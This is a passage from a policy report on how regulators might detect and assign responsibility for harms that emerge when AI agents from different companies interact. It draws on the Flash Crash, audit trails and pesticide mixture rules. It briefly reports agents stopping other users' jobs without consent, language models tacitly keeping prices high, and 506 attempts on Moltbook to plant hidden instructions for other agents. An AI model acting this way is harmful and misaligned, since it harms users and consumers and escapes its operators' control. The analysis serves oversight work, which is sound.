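The 9% rule made the program part of a feedback loop. The rule was based on the assumption that the market could absorb more selling when volume was high, but volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts among themselves. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the program sells 900 in the next. If the firms that buy those 900 quickly resell them to each other and volume doubles to 20,000, the program then sells 1,800, even though no new buyer plans to hold the contracts. The joint report describes this kind of rapid reselling among high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds.

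The published figures fit that account. If the program kept to its target, about 390,000 contracts were traded while it sold its 35,000. Yet Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders and other intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts, less than a fifth of what the program sold. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the share market.

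### Whether any program was faulty

The seller, the fund manager Waddell & Reed, said that markets normally absorb trades of that size easily, according to FOW. The high-frequency traders could make a similar defence. Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade, with account numbers, for the day of the crash and the three days before. They compared, second by second, how each group's holdings moved with the price. This relationship changed during the crash for the slower intermediaries but not for the high-frequency traders. Someone who tested one of the fast programs on 5 May, the day before the crash, would therefore have seen much the same behaviour as on 6 May.

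The selling program had an obvious weakness, because it sold billions of dollars of contracts without regard to price. A careful test of that program alone might have shown this danger, but it would not have shown how much other firms' trading would speed the program up. The crash was therefore partly an interaction harm and partly a harm from one poorly designed system.

The official explanation was also incomplete. *Who Pays and How Much?*, by the law firm Norris McLaughlin, recounts that investigators years later traced the crash to abusive trading in London. The trader had placed large sell orders that he meant to cancel, which led other traders' programs to predict a fall. How much he contributed is disputed, but his case shows that records of completed trades are not enough, because they leave out canceled orders.

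### Brakes that need no diagnosis

The exchange's five-second pause stopped the fall in the E-mini but applied only to that contract. Hundreds of individual shares kept falling while the futures recovered, so US regulators extended the idea to the share market. By mid-June 2010, about five weeks after the crash, exchanges had begun to halt trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved 10% in five minutes. A committee of eight academics and regulators later made 14 recommendations, including an extension of these temporary measures, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

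Price bands replaced the single-share halts from 2013. For most large companies' shares, no trade may be more than 5% above or below the average price of the previous five minutes. If a share's price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. Trading across the whole share market stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, again at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. Falls of 7% triggered a halt four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

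These brakes need only a publicly visible price and someone with authority over every exchange. Because they don't depend on knowing which programs are reacting to which, they took weeks to introduce, while the official explanation of the crash took months.

The same approach would be riskier elsewhere. An investor who has to wait five minutes to sell shares loses little, whereas a halt in medicine orders could leave a patient without treatment. A ceiling on price rises would be safer, but someone would have to set it without knowing whether a rise came from a loop between agents or from a factory fire. Where agents crowd a clinic's calendar or interfere with each other's code, no single number like a price shows the problem.

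### Fourteen years to build a shared record

On 26 May 2010, twenty days after the crash, the SEC proposed a shared record of stock trading, partly to help regulators deal with such events. The agency reviewed the result in April 2026 in its *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026).

Regulators had plenty of data before then, but it was scattered. They sent brokers questionnaires known as blue sheets, and from the late 1980s requested the same information electronically. Separate systems recorded orders for some shares and for options. Merging these records was slow and prone to error because they often lacked common fields showing which entries belonged to the same order. Anyone trying to combine the logs of A, B and C in the medicine market would have the same problem.

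The Consolidated Audit Trail solves this with identification numbers. Exchanges and brokers report when an order begins, where they send it, and whether they change, cancel or complete it. A central database links the numbers from each step and gives the chain one identifier. A regulator can then follow an order from one broker to another and on to an exchange, or one customer's trading across several brokers.

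The SEC adopted the rule in 2012 and approved the industry's detailed plan in 2016. The exchanges reported the system complete in July 2024, fourteen years after the crash. Under the 2016 plan, the system was expected to receive about 14.6 trillion records a year, but it received 154 trillion in 2024. The agency had estimated running costs of $55.8 million a year, but the first budget for 2025 was over $248 million. Cuts have since brought the 2026 budget down to about $156 million.

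In July 2025 a federal court struck down the plan for who would pay for the database after a challenge by the trading firm Citadel Securities and an industry group, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025). Another lawsuit challenges the SEC's authority to require the database at all.

There was a second fight over privacy, and the American Securities Association led the industry's opposition to the data collection. In February 2025 the SEC allowed the exchanges to stop collecting the names, addresses and birth years of individual US investors, and in January 2026 it made the change permanent. Regulators can still use a code to follow one customer's trades, but they must ask the broker who the customer is. This is probably a good compromise for AI agents too, because regulators tracing a loop need to know that the same system acted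 at several points, but much less often need to know whom it served.

On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the database from the 29 exchanges and associations that run it, and to pay for it with money from Congress. The American Securities Association welcomed the proposal and said the system had long been "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (Legis1, 2026) reports that firms would have to keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time and can comment until 25 January 2027. SEC chairman Paul Atkins expects the transition to last until late 2027, according to FTF News.

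The record still covers shares and options but not futures, so it would not contain the E-mini orders that set off the crash. The CFTC gets futures data separately, so investigators of a similar crash would still have to combine records from two agencies, although both agencies now have better records.

A shared record for AI agents might not take as long or cost as much as the one for share trading. Share traders can react in thousandths of a second, so working out the order of events requires very accurate clocks and a record of every quote. In the medicine market, where one round of the loop takes an hour, clocks that agree to the minute would be enough. But the disputes over money and privacy had little to do with speed, and companies that sell agents would have the same reasons to object.

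### The European Systemic Risk Board's warning

Financial regulators also oversee the financial system as a whole, in addition to checking each bank. This is called macroprudential supervision. A bank that sells bonds to raise cash when their price falls is being prudent. If fifty banks do so in the same week, their sales push the price down further and weaken all fifty, even though a supervisor looking at any one of them would have approved.

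In the EU this work belongs to the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), set up in 2010 after the financial crisis. Central banks and financial supervisors sit on its General Board, including Sweden's (Sveriges Riksbank, *ESRB warns of vulnerabilities in the financial system*, 2026). The ESRB assesses the financial system as a whole, so it can study dangers that no single bank's records would reveal. It uses "systemic risk" in that sense, unlike the AI Act.

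On 7 July 2026 the ESRB published its *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026). Its General Board had raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" to "severe" in June, according to the ESRB's *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). The most capable AI models can find flaws in software and write working attacks in minutes or hours, which used to take human experts days or weeks.

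Part of the danger comes from how banks patch their software. A bank normally tests a patch before installing it, because a faulty patch can cause an outage. If AI reveals many critical flaws at once, the bank must either leave some of them open for longer or test less. Each bank could choose sensibly for itself, and several could still suffer attacks or outages at the same time. These problems could then spread, because banks depend on each other and on the same software.

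Most of this risk comes from attackers using AI to exploit weaknesses in software that many banks share, not from interactions between AI systems. But the warning shows that a body with a broad enough unit of assessment can take up an AI risk without waiting for a new AI law. The ESRB also promises to reassess the situation every quarter.

The ESRB cannot give orders to banks. Authorities that receive a formal recommendation from it must act or explain why they have not, but a warning carries no such duty. In its June warning, the ESRB asked authorities to take its concerns into account within their existing mandates. The European Central Bank does have power over banks because it supervises the largest ones directly, and it has asked them for action plans by 31 October 2026.

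This division works reasonably well when banks can make the fix. If the ESRB discovered a dangerous loop between several banks' trading agents, for example, a banking supervisor could act on the finding. But the ESRB considers that defensive efforts by single organisations would be insufficient, and that the response must include AI developers, software companies and the volunteers who maintain open-source code. The warning does not oblige any of these groups to take part, so if the best fix were in a developer's model, the ESRB could do little more than publish its findings.

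### Pesticides that harm in the same way

US pesticide regulators long studied one chemical at a time, and often one route into the body, such as food or drinking water. The Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) *Guidance on Cumulative Risk Assessment of Pesticide Chemicals* explains that they paid less attention to people's exposure to several pesticides at once. The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 requires the EPA to consider the available evidence on the combined effects of substances with a "common mechanism of toxicity" when it sets the maximum residue of a pesticide allowed on food.

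Toxicologists have a simple measure for such combinations, the hazard index. They divide a person's exposure to each chemical by the safe level for that chemical and add the results:

hazard index = (exposure 1 ÷ safe level 1) + (exposure 2 ÷ safe level 2) + …

Suppose a child's food contains residues of four pesticides that harm nerves in the same way, each at 0.4 of its safe level. Each passes easily when tested separately, but together they come to 4 × 0.4 = 1.6, which is above the limit of 1. Adding them is reasonable because the body responds to the four roughly as it would to a larger dose of one. The combined dose leaves a smaller safety margin than the limit is meant to preserve, though the child will not necessarily fall ill.

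The index shows that exposure is too high, but not whose product should change. Banning one of the four pesticides leaves the index at 1.2, banning two leaves it at 0.8, and cutting all four to 0.25 of their safe levels brings it to exactly 1. Each manufacturer would prefer the others to make the cut. The EPA can decide who must because it sets the limit for every pesticide in the group, but no authority could do the same for A, B and C.

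The medicine scare involved a feedback loop, but the residues do not react to each other. Each stays at 0.4 regardless of the other three, so the combined harm is much easier to calculate.

### The organophosphate assessment

The EPA began with organophosphates, a family of insecticides that affect the nervous system. It first had to decide which of them shared a mechanism, meaning that they cause the same toxic effect in the same organ through essentially the same sequence of biochemical events, according to an OECD case study. The agency then compared the chemicals' strength, so that a small dose of a potent one counted as much as a larger dose of a weak one. Finally, it combined exposure from food, drinking water and use around the home.

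The law gave the EPA until August 2006 to review every residue limit in force when the law passed. The EPA published a preliminary organophosphate assessment in December 2001 and a revised version in June 2002, according to its *Common Mechanism Groups; Cumulative Exposure and Risk Assessment*. The last update, EPA's *Organophosphorus Cumulative Risk Assessment* (2006), is dated 31 July 2006, three days before the deadline. It is 522 pages long without its appendices. By 2012 the agency had assessed five groups of pesticides.

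An official announcing the revised assessment said it strongly supported confidence in the safety of the food supply. The EPA partly credited restrictions it had imposed in earlier years, from lower application rates to bans on particular uses. Because those restrictions came before the assessment was finished, it is hard to tell how many resulted from the combined total and how many would have followed from studying each chemical separately.

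Critics think the EPA has been measuring the wrong harm. Earthjustice, an environmental law organisation, petitioned the agency to revoke the remaining organophosphate limits by October 2022 and to base its assessments on a level that would protect children from learning disabilities. If the chemicals affect a child's brain at doses lower than those the EPA uses as its benchmark, the agency could add up the doses correctly and still wrongly conclude that they are safe. An assessment of AI agents could fail in the same way. In the experiments by Paliskara and colleagues, groups of agents often scored higher overall when some of them had stopped other users' jobs without consent, so a regulator who measured only total output would have missed the harm.

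The method also depends on choosing the right group. The EPA adds up chemicals with a common mechanism, so two pesticides that damage a child's health in different ways can stay in separate totals. For AI, the natural equivalent might be to group agents that act on the same thing, such as the price of one medicine. It would be easy to leave out C's news agent because it neither buys nor sells, but that would hide the loop.

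### Leaving room for unknown mixtures

A study as thorough as the organophosphate assessment takes years for each group of chemicals. The EU has debated a quicker alternative for industrial chemicals, called a mixture allocation factor or mixture assessment factor. Regulators would divide the safe level of every chemical by a fixed number to leave room for exposure to other chemicals. With a factor of 4, each of the four residues could reach only 0.25 of its safe level, so together they would stay within the limit without any company needing to know about the other three.

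Supporters point out that nobody can catalogue all the mixtures people encounter. Assessing each chemical alone amounts to assuming that exposure to everything else is zero, which is certainly wrong. Opponents, particularly in industry, say that a flat factor would restrict chemicals that never occur in a dangerous mixture. They prefer studies of the mixtures that cause concern.

Much of the dispute is about the size of the factor. With a factor of 4, exposure to a chemical that people meet on its own, at a harmless 0.9 of its safe level, would have to fall to 0.25 of that level. Ten chemicals at that limit would still add up to 2.5 times the safe level. In its chemicals strategy of October 2020, the European Commission promised to assess how to bring such a factor into REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, but it then repeatedly postponed the revision of REACH that was to settle the question.

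A regulator could set a similar rule for AI agents, for example that no agent in the medicine market may respond to a 1% change with a change of more than 1%. B would have to drop from 1.2 to 1 and C from 1.1 to 1, while A could stay at 0.8. The product for the loop would then be 0.8, so the scare would fade, even though no company had seen another's figures.

But the rule would fail if the market had more agents than the regulator expected. If two news agents replaced C, and each raised alarm by 0.7% for every 1% rise in prices, both would be well within the limit. Their effects on alarm would add up to 1.4, so the product would be 0.8 × 1 × 1.4 = 1.12, and the scare would grow faster than it did originally. A fixed margin can save a regulator from studying every interaction, but the regulator still has to know roughly how many systems are interacting.

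### What regulators of AI agents would have to build

The SEC and the EPA both knew whom and what they were regulating, because brokers and exchanges must register with the SEC, and companies normally cannot sell a pesticide until the EPA has registered it. No comparable register exists for AI agents. The ESRB considers it hard to establish where AI is used even within one financial institution, because AI appears in customer services, internal agents and connections with other companies. Lists of businesses are only a partial substitute. Germany had a complete list of petrol stations, but economists still had to guess which ones used pricing software.

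Data on AI agents are patchy. Germany's fuel price feed is compulsory, vetted researchers can request data from very large platforms, and developers must report some incidents. But companies do not have to give agents identification numbers that would let an investigator follow one agent's action into another company's logs. Older share-trading records lacked such numbers, so regulators had large amounts of data that they could not reliably join. Agreeing on the numbers before agents are widespread would be much easier than adding them later.

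The EPA's model of how effects combine is probably the hardest thing to copy. Share-trading regulators never had a comparable model. They could reconstruct a crash from records and stop the next one at a price limit, but they could not add up the risk of each trading program in advance. Models of AI agents are at a similar stage. When agents exchange prices and orders, as in the medicine market, economists can estimate how strongly each responds and multiply the figures. But experiments have not yet produced a general rule for agents that write code or book appointments together. In the tests by Srinivasan and colleagues, the disadvantage of working in a team varied widely between tasks, even for the same model.

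An assessor would also need authority over someone who could act on the result. The EPA can lower a residue limit, and US regulators can require exchanges to stop trading. In the medicine market, authority over any one of the three companies would be enough, because each could end the scare on its own.

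## Proposals to place the duty on companies

In share trading and pesticides, public bodies took over the search for combined effects. Several researchers would instead leave that search with the companies that build and use AI, which already have the systems, logs and engineers. The researchers would also widen what those companies must look for.

Nugteren's brief for Mila contains detailed proposals for placing the duty on companies. Nugteren, who also works on responsible AI at Microsoft, would introduce most of them through guidance and technical standards under the AI Act, so they would need little new legislation.

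### Interaction tests and written caveats

Nugteren wants the European Commission to require interaction tests for high-risk systems and general-purpose models whenever a provider can foresee that its product will interact with other agents. Since no provider can test its product with every possible agent, the tests would cover types of situations, checking how a system behaves under competitive pressure, when it receives conflicting instructions, and when it must coordinate with systems that have different goals.

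Such tests can reveal risks that a company would miss by testing its own model alone. Nugteren reports that in an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases when combined, compared with under 3% when they worked separately. The experiment studied deliberate misuse, so it doesn't show how often ordinary agents go wrong together.

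Under the cheapest proposal, a provider that had not run interaction tests would have to say so in its documentation. A pharmacy choosing between two pricing agents could then prefer the tested one. A company would also find it harder to plead ignorance after an accident, because it would have stated in writing that it had not run the tests. But if every product carried the same caveat, buyers would soon stop reading it.

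Nugteren would divide responsibility according to what each party can see. Model providers would document what they know about how their models interact. System providers and deployers, who see where a product runs, would have the main responsibility for testing it there. This is fair to model providers, but it could reward companies for keeping few logs, since a company that sees little could argue that it has little responsibility. The rule therefore needs a minimum standard for what companies must record.

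The AI Office and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would also write contract templates that deployers could use to demand agent identification, logs and safeguards for coordination from sellers. A small pharmacy could then ask for the same protections as a large chain without paying a lawyer to draft them.

The testing duty would still not cover most agents, because most are neither high-risk systems nor general-purpose models. Nugteren therefore suggests that the Commission consider adding agents above certain thresholds of autonomy or capability to the high-risk list. The thresholds would depend on how far an agent acts on its own initiative and how sensitive its tools are. A's shopping agents, which spend people's money, might qualify. B's pricing agents might not if they follow a simple rule, although they are equally part of the loop. The Commission can add uses only within Annex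 III's eight areas, so a threshold for agents in every field might require an amendment to the Act.

### Shared test environments

Nugteren also proposes sandboxes, controlled environments in which several providers test their systems together. Reid and colleagues describe a version in which companies run their agents under conditions close to real use and share the results. This would avoid duplicated work. If 100 companies each built stand-ins for the other 99 companies' agents, they would build 9,900 in total, many of them inaccurate. In a shared environment, each company would submit its real agent once.

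Companies would worry about revealing their strategies to rivals. A neutral host could keep each agent's instructions secret, but a rival could still learn a pricing agent's strategy by sending it thousands of fake orders. The host could reduce this risk by reporting only the combined result. In the medicine market, it could tell all three companies that the loop's product was 1.056 without revealing any company's figure.

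Competition law gives companies another reason to be careful. Four UK regulators, working together as the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, note in *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) that the competition authority could become involved if an agent's activities amounted to exchanging commercially sensitive information with competitors. Rival sellers would need clear rules on which test results they could share.

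Nugteren names a body to lead each recommendation but does not set out a budget, so it is less clear who would pay. Providers would presumably pay for their own tests, as they do for other safety work. A shared environment is harder to fund because each company benefits when the others take part, whether or not it contributes. A similar problem led to a court case over the US share-trading database. A flat fee would burden small firms most, so a charge based on revenue or on an agent's volume of transactions would be fairer. Nugteren recommends pilots before anyone writes binding standards, and the pilots would at least show what the tests cost.

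Test results would also go out of date. Reid and colleagues give the example of a booking agent that passes a test alongside a handful of other agents. Six months later, it may be competing for scarce slots with dozens of agents from many providers. A sandbox would therefore have to run continuously, which would add to the cost.

### Agent identifiers and interaction logs

Companies cannot investigate an interaction if they don't know which systems took part. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving agents IDs. An ID could show other parties who is responsible for an agent and what certifications it has. It could also link any sub-agents to the agent that created them, which would help investigators after an incident. Existing access tokens identify an agent to an online service but do not cover interactions between agents, and an internet address may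 not reliably identify one running copy of an agent.

IDs could spread without a law if companies refused to deal with agents that lacked them. But attackers could steal IDs or use them to target particular agents and their users.

Someone also has to issue the IDs. Reid and colleagues find that the technical building blocks are mature but that no widely trusted issuer exists for agents on the open internet. They compare the problem to website security, where the free service Let's Encrypt made certificates nearly universal. A standards body with government funding might do the same for agents, but none has taken on the job. According to *AI Identity* (2026), no technical standard covers the full life cycle of delegation to agents.

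Payment companies have made more progress in their own field. Mastercard's Agent Pay, launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant, the merchant's bank and the buyer's bank see that an agent made a purchase. A similar system would let pharmacies in the medicine market see that agents had caused a surge in orders.

Anita Srinivasan (2026), in a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, argues that the technology for tracing agents is emerging but that companies have no legal duty to use it. Srinivasan would require a log at every handoff from one agent to another. The log would record which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which developer built it. Reid and colleagues suggest that each company also sign its part of the record cryptographically. A signature commits the company to one version of events, though it doesn't prove that the record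 is true.

Handoff logs suit a travel agent that delegates a hotel search to another company's agent. They are much less suited to the medicine market, where only orders pass directly from one company's system to another's. C's agent reads public prices and publishes a post, and A's agents read the post. To capture the whole loop, companies would also have to log what their agents read and how it changed the agents' behaviour. That would produce far more data and raise more privacy concerns.

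### Whether liability already supplies an owner

Liability gives companies a reason to look for harms, so it might make a separate duty to identify them unnecessary. The best test of this idea is the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament.

Under the text from the Council of the European Union, companies that are liable for the same damage can be jointly and severally liable. If a patient claimed full compensation from A, A could seek a contribution from B and C under national law. The directive's rules on evidence may be even more useful. If a patient presents a plausible case, the court must order the defendants to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets. A patient who sued A, B and C together could bring all three companies' logs before one judge. If a company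 failed to disclose its evidence, the court would presume that its product was defective unless the company proved otherwise.

Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. These rules solve much of the problem of untraceable causes. They work best when one product is clearly at fault and the patient cannot examine how it works.

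The medicine market lacks such a product. Joint liability applies only to companies that are already liable, so the patient must still establish, with or without a presumption, that each defendant's product was defective. Company A could reply that when alarm rises, its agents' response rises by less. A company can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence gets weaker as researchers publish more experiments on interacting agents.

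The directive also leaves out many losses. It covers death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. It does not cover the extra money households spend on medicine during a scare, or the extra money German drivers spent on petrol. Other laws might allow a claim, but few people would sue over a loss as small as €2 a tank.

Companies may not act even when they are certain to be held liable. Suppose the shortage causes €3 million in damages, which the three companies split equally, and any one of them could prevent it for €1.2 million. No company would spend €1.2 million on its own to avoid a €1 million share, although doing so would prevent €3 million in damages. Joint and several liability doesn't change this if the companies still end up splitting the bill. They could each pay €400,000 to prevent the shortage, but they would first have to find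 the loop.

Anita Srinivasan wants legislators to write explicit rules for harms that involve several developers' agents. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops a defendant from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. Srinivasan points out that the law does not settle how to divide liability when three companies' systems interact. One option in the post is to presume that the developer of the orchestrating agent, which hands out tasks to the others, is primarily responsible. That developer would face most of the €3 million and have good reason to spend €1.2 million on prevention. But the medicine market has no orchestrating agent, so the presumption would not apply to anyone.

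English law has similar strengths and gaps. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group, concluded that existing law can handle most harms from AI, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026). Some duties stay with an organisation whatever tools it uses. For instance, a hospital must treat its patients safely, so it would probably be liable for harm from its AI even if it had used the AI carefully.

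The taskforce also sees no reason in principle why courts could not apply a rule called material contribution. Under this rule, when several parties have each breached a duty of care and contributed to a single harm, a claimant may not have to prove that the harm depended on any one breach. This would help claimants if 100 companies ran shopping agents and none could have stopped the scare alone, but they would still have to show that each company was careless. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, the statement also finds that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harms further down the chain.

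Contracts between the companies would not fill the gap, because a contract does not normally protect someone who is not a party to it, such as the patient. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the taskforce left open how contracts between the parties to a multi-agent system would affect negligence claims.

The four UK regulators hold that an organisation remains responsible for complying with the law however autonomous its agents are. This is sensible because it stops companies from blaming their software. But the DRCF paper, which is not a statement of policy, also accepts that harm can emerge from a network of agents when none of them looks problematic alone. The principle makes each company responsible for its own agents without making any company responsible for harm that arises from the way different companies' agents interact.

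### Competition law and pricing agents

Competition law can protect buyers from a loss that the directive leaves out, the higher prices that result when companies restrict competition. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority can also study a whole market, which is a much better way to assess pricing agents than studying a single product. The DRCF paper tells businesses to be mindful of collusion when they let agents set prices, and cites experiments in which language models kept prices high without being told to.

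The law is much weaker when there is no agreement. Each agent may learn separately that price cuts are unprofitable, and Reid and colleagues expect this kind of collusion to be hard to establish afterwards. They also point out that the companies running the agents usually profit from it. A seller with a duty to look for collusion would therefore put its own profits at risk by finding it, so someone else would have to check its work.

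In the medicine market, A, B and C don't compete with one another, and the loop doesn't depend on any agreement. An authority might investigate B if its agents shared information between rival pharmacies. Stopping the sharing might not weaken the loop, because a pharmacy's agent can raise prices in response to its own orders alone.

### Operators of marketplaces and protocols

When agents interact in one marketplace, its operator can see more than any participant. Reid and colleagues find that an operator could require joint tests, keep shared logs, monitor all the agents together and halt trading automatically. They identify who could act but do not recommend legally requiring anyone to do so.

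*Operational Agency* (2026) goes further. It argues that an operator who lets agents interact without restriction or moderation has made a decision about safety, and that courts should judge that decision by the same duty of care as a developer's decision to leave out content filters.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, shows why this could work. Reid and colleagues cite a study that found 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant hidden instructions for other agents, including 60 duplicate posts from one source. Moltbook's operator could easily detect all 60 duplicates, whereas the owner of a single agent might notice only one.

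EU product liability law already takes a small step in this direction. An online marketplace that appears to consumers to be the seller can be liable for a defective product. But this is only a duty to pay compensation, and the marketplace can avoid it by naming a responsible company within a month.

Protocols are less promising. The people who maintain Google's Agent2Agent, for example, a common language for agents, could add a field for IDs, but they couldn't monitor the messages because they don't carry them. The developer of an orchestrating agent can see the tasks it delegates but not necessarily what happens further down the chain. On the open internet there may be no operator.

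A marketplace also earns money from sales, so it may hesitate to halt them. Giving it more control over other companies' agents could strengthen its market power, and the UK regulators already worry that a few large firms may come to dominate. A size threshold like the one in the Digital Services Act would at least spare small marketplaces the cost of monitoring.

### Which proposals would have found the medicine loop

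Interaction tests could have found the problem, even if A knew nothing about its partners' settings. Reid and colleagues suggest testing against a range of simulated partners. Suppose A keeps its own figure at 0.8 and tries five figures for the pricing agents (0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3) and the same five for the news agent. The scare grows in 10 of the 25 combinations, so A would learn that its agents can contribute to a growing scare in many plausible markets.

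This works only if A thinks to include a news agent in the simulation. A's obvious partners are pharmacies, and a simulation with only pharmacies would not reproduce the feedback loop. None of the situations on Nugteren's list would clearly prompt A to add a news agent. A testing standard could fix this by requiring companies to feed their product's effects back into its inputs through any public source the product reads.

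Acting on the result would also require A to cut its figure much further than the real market requires. To be safe in all 25 combinations, A would have to go from 0.8 to about 0.59, although 0.757 is enough in the real market. A shared sandbox would spare A most of this cut because it would use the real agents of B and C. It would have to run for many rounds, since the first round adds only about half a percentage point to the scare, which could easily be mistaken for noise.

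A marketplace operator would probably not find the loop, because it would see orders and prices but not the posts, which appear on another company's platform. It could still slow the scare by making pharmacies wait before changing prices. If each round took a day instead of an hour, alarm would be about 15% above normal after a week, instead of 37% after a day. That would give pharmacists and officials time to intervene.

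The shared sandbox is therefore the best of these proposals for the medicine market, but someone has to bring the right companies together. Company A might invite Company B because their agents trade with each other. Neither has an obvious reason to invite Company C, a news company, and C has no obvious reason to join.

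## Proposals for a public body to assess the whole ecosystem

A public body could bring A, B and C together even if none of them knew that the other two mattered. It could assess the whole medicine market, much as regulators now study share trading and pesticide mixtures. Researchers have proposed several ways to start doing this for AI, mostly by giving regulators more information or expertise.

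### Pooled information, joint investigations and reviews by every regulator

Gardhouse and colleagues make the most modest proposal. They argue that when agents from different companies interact, regulators need information that no single company can obtain. As a first step, they propose that the AI Office or another central body pool the information authorities already collect under the AI Act. This would not require companies to write anything new. Model providers already send the Office their Model Reports, and once the high-risk rules apply, providers will register their systems in an EU database and some deployers will register summaries of their fundamental rights assessments.

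This would help only a little with the loop between the benefits office and the bank. An official could see that both systems were in use, but the best clues to the loop are in the technical files, which providers normally hand over only when an authority asks for them. It would hardly help with the medicine market, because A, B and C submit almost nothing under the Act. Gardhouse and colleagues also point out that most reporting takes place before a product goes on the market. They want regulators to have a continuing view of how agents behave in use.

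Nugteren recommends guidance on joint investigations, in which providers share evidence after their systems have caused harm together. This recommendation includes voluntary pilots to explore what investigators could disclose afterwards, so that other companies can learn from the case. Nugteren also recommends a team of multi-agent specialists inside the AI Office, with links to sector regulators and competition authorities.

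Joint investigations would begin only after someone had been hurt. The specialist team could look earlier, which makes it the closest of Nugteren's recommendations to a public duty to identify interaction harms. But creating the team would not oblige it to look for these harms, and unless someone told it to search particular markets, it could spend all its time answering providers' questions.

Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, proposed in testimony to Canadian members of parliament (available on openparliament.ca) that every regulator carry out a "regulatory impact analysis" of its own field. Hadfield criticised the approach of the EU and of Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, in which companies check whether their own products can cause harm. Hadfield expected AI agents to buy, sell and run websites, and wanted to know how this would change the equilibrium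 of whole markets and institutions. A financial regulator, for example, would examine whether it could still keep markets liquid and reliable.

This plan benefits from the knowledge, data and legal powers that regulators already have in their fields. A medicines agency that tracks shortages could ask pharmacies which pricing software they use. But the medicine loop crosses several fields. The medicines agency might look no further than the pharmacies, a competition authority would find no agreement between sellers, and a media regulator would find accurate news. Hadfield's plan would therefore work best alongside a central team like Nugteren's, which could compare the regulators' results.

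### What the AI Office may do and what it must do

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information about general-purpose models, obtain access to them and require corrective measures, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The table shows how the most relevant articles apply to a search for interaction harms.

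| Article | What it provides for | Power or duty? | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | The Scientific Panel alerts the AI Office to a risk | Power | A general-purpose model |
| 92 | The AI Office evaluates a model | Power | A general-purpose model |
| 93 | The Commission requests safeguards or a recall | Power | A model's provider |
| 112 | The Commission reviews the Act | Duty | The Act itself |

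The Scientific Panel has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. A simple majority must support an alert, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), so 31 members would have to agree. The alert must also give a contact point for the model's provider, according to the European Commission's *Article 90*, so the panel could not send one about the medicine market as such. It could probably send three alerts, one for each underlying model, and attach the same description of the loop to all of them. But the panel must suspect a "concrete identifiable risk", so someone would already need a rough idea of the loop.

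The AI Office can begin an evaluation without an alert. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets it evaluate "the general-purpose AI model concerned" after consulting the AI Board, on which the member states sit. It can do so to check a provider's compliance when the Office lacks enough information, or to investigate systemic risks. The singular "model" suggests a separate evaluation for each model, but the article does not forbid running several evaluations at once or testing one model alongside others.

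The detailed rules would make such a test realistic. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand the same access that a provider's own employees have, including to the model's weights and the computers that host it. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would track the evaluators. The access must suit the aims of the evaluation, and testing how a model behaves with competitors' models seems a reasonable aim.

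A provider might object that the risk is not systemic under the Act's definition, because less advanced models could cause it too. Hacker and colleagues would change the definition so that it no longer excludes such risks, and would drop the requirement of a significant impact on the EU market. Their reforms do not include an ecosystem-level assessment by a regulator, but they would give the Office a stronger legal basis for attempting one.

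Even a joint evaluation would test models rather than the products that A, B and C built on them. The Office could test some products in a sandbox. In the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council allowed it to set up an EU-level sandbox for the systems it supervises, which are mainly those built by the model's own provider or integrated into a very large platform. The Office also doesn't have to set one up. Companies join by agreeing a plan with the authority, so C could choose not to take part. The sandbox is meant for a limited period before a system goes on the market, but the mix of agents in the market keeps changing afterwards.

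Article 93 lets the Commission ask a model's provider for mitigation measures if an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. The article lists this ground separately from non-compliance, so the Commission could act even if the provider had followed every rule. This power is well suited to harms that arise between systems, but it covers only the companies that provide models.

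The clear duties are in Article 112, and they are to review the law rather than the market. The European Commission's *Article 112* requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change the list of high-risk uses in Annex III or the list of banned practices. The first report on these yearly reviews, published by the Council of the European Union, left the eight areas of Annex III for a later review, due by 2 August 2028. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act, that later review must also cover amendments to make supervision more effective, so it would be a natural occasion to propose requiring the AI Office to look for interaction harms.

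Such a change could take years. The AI Act took about three years and four months from proposal to entry into force. At that pace, a proposal made in August 2028 would become law around December 2031. The Omnibus took about eight months, from November 2025 to July 2026, so a narrow amendment proposed at the same time could be in force by the spring of 2029. The Commission doesn't have to wait for the review before proposing a change.

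### An assessment of the medicine market in six steps

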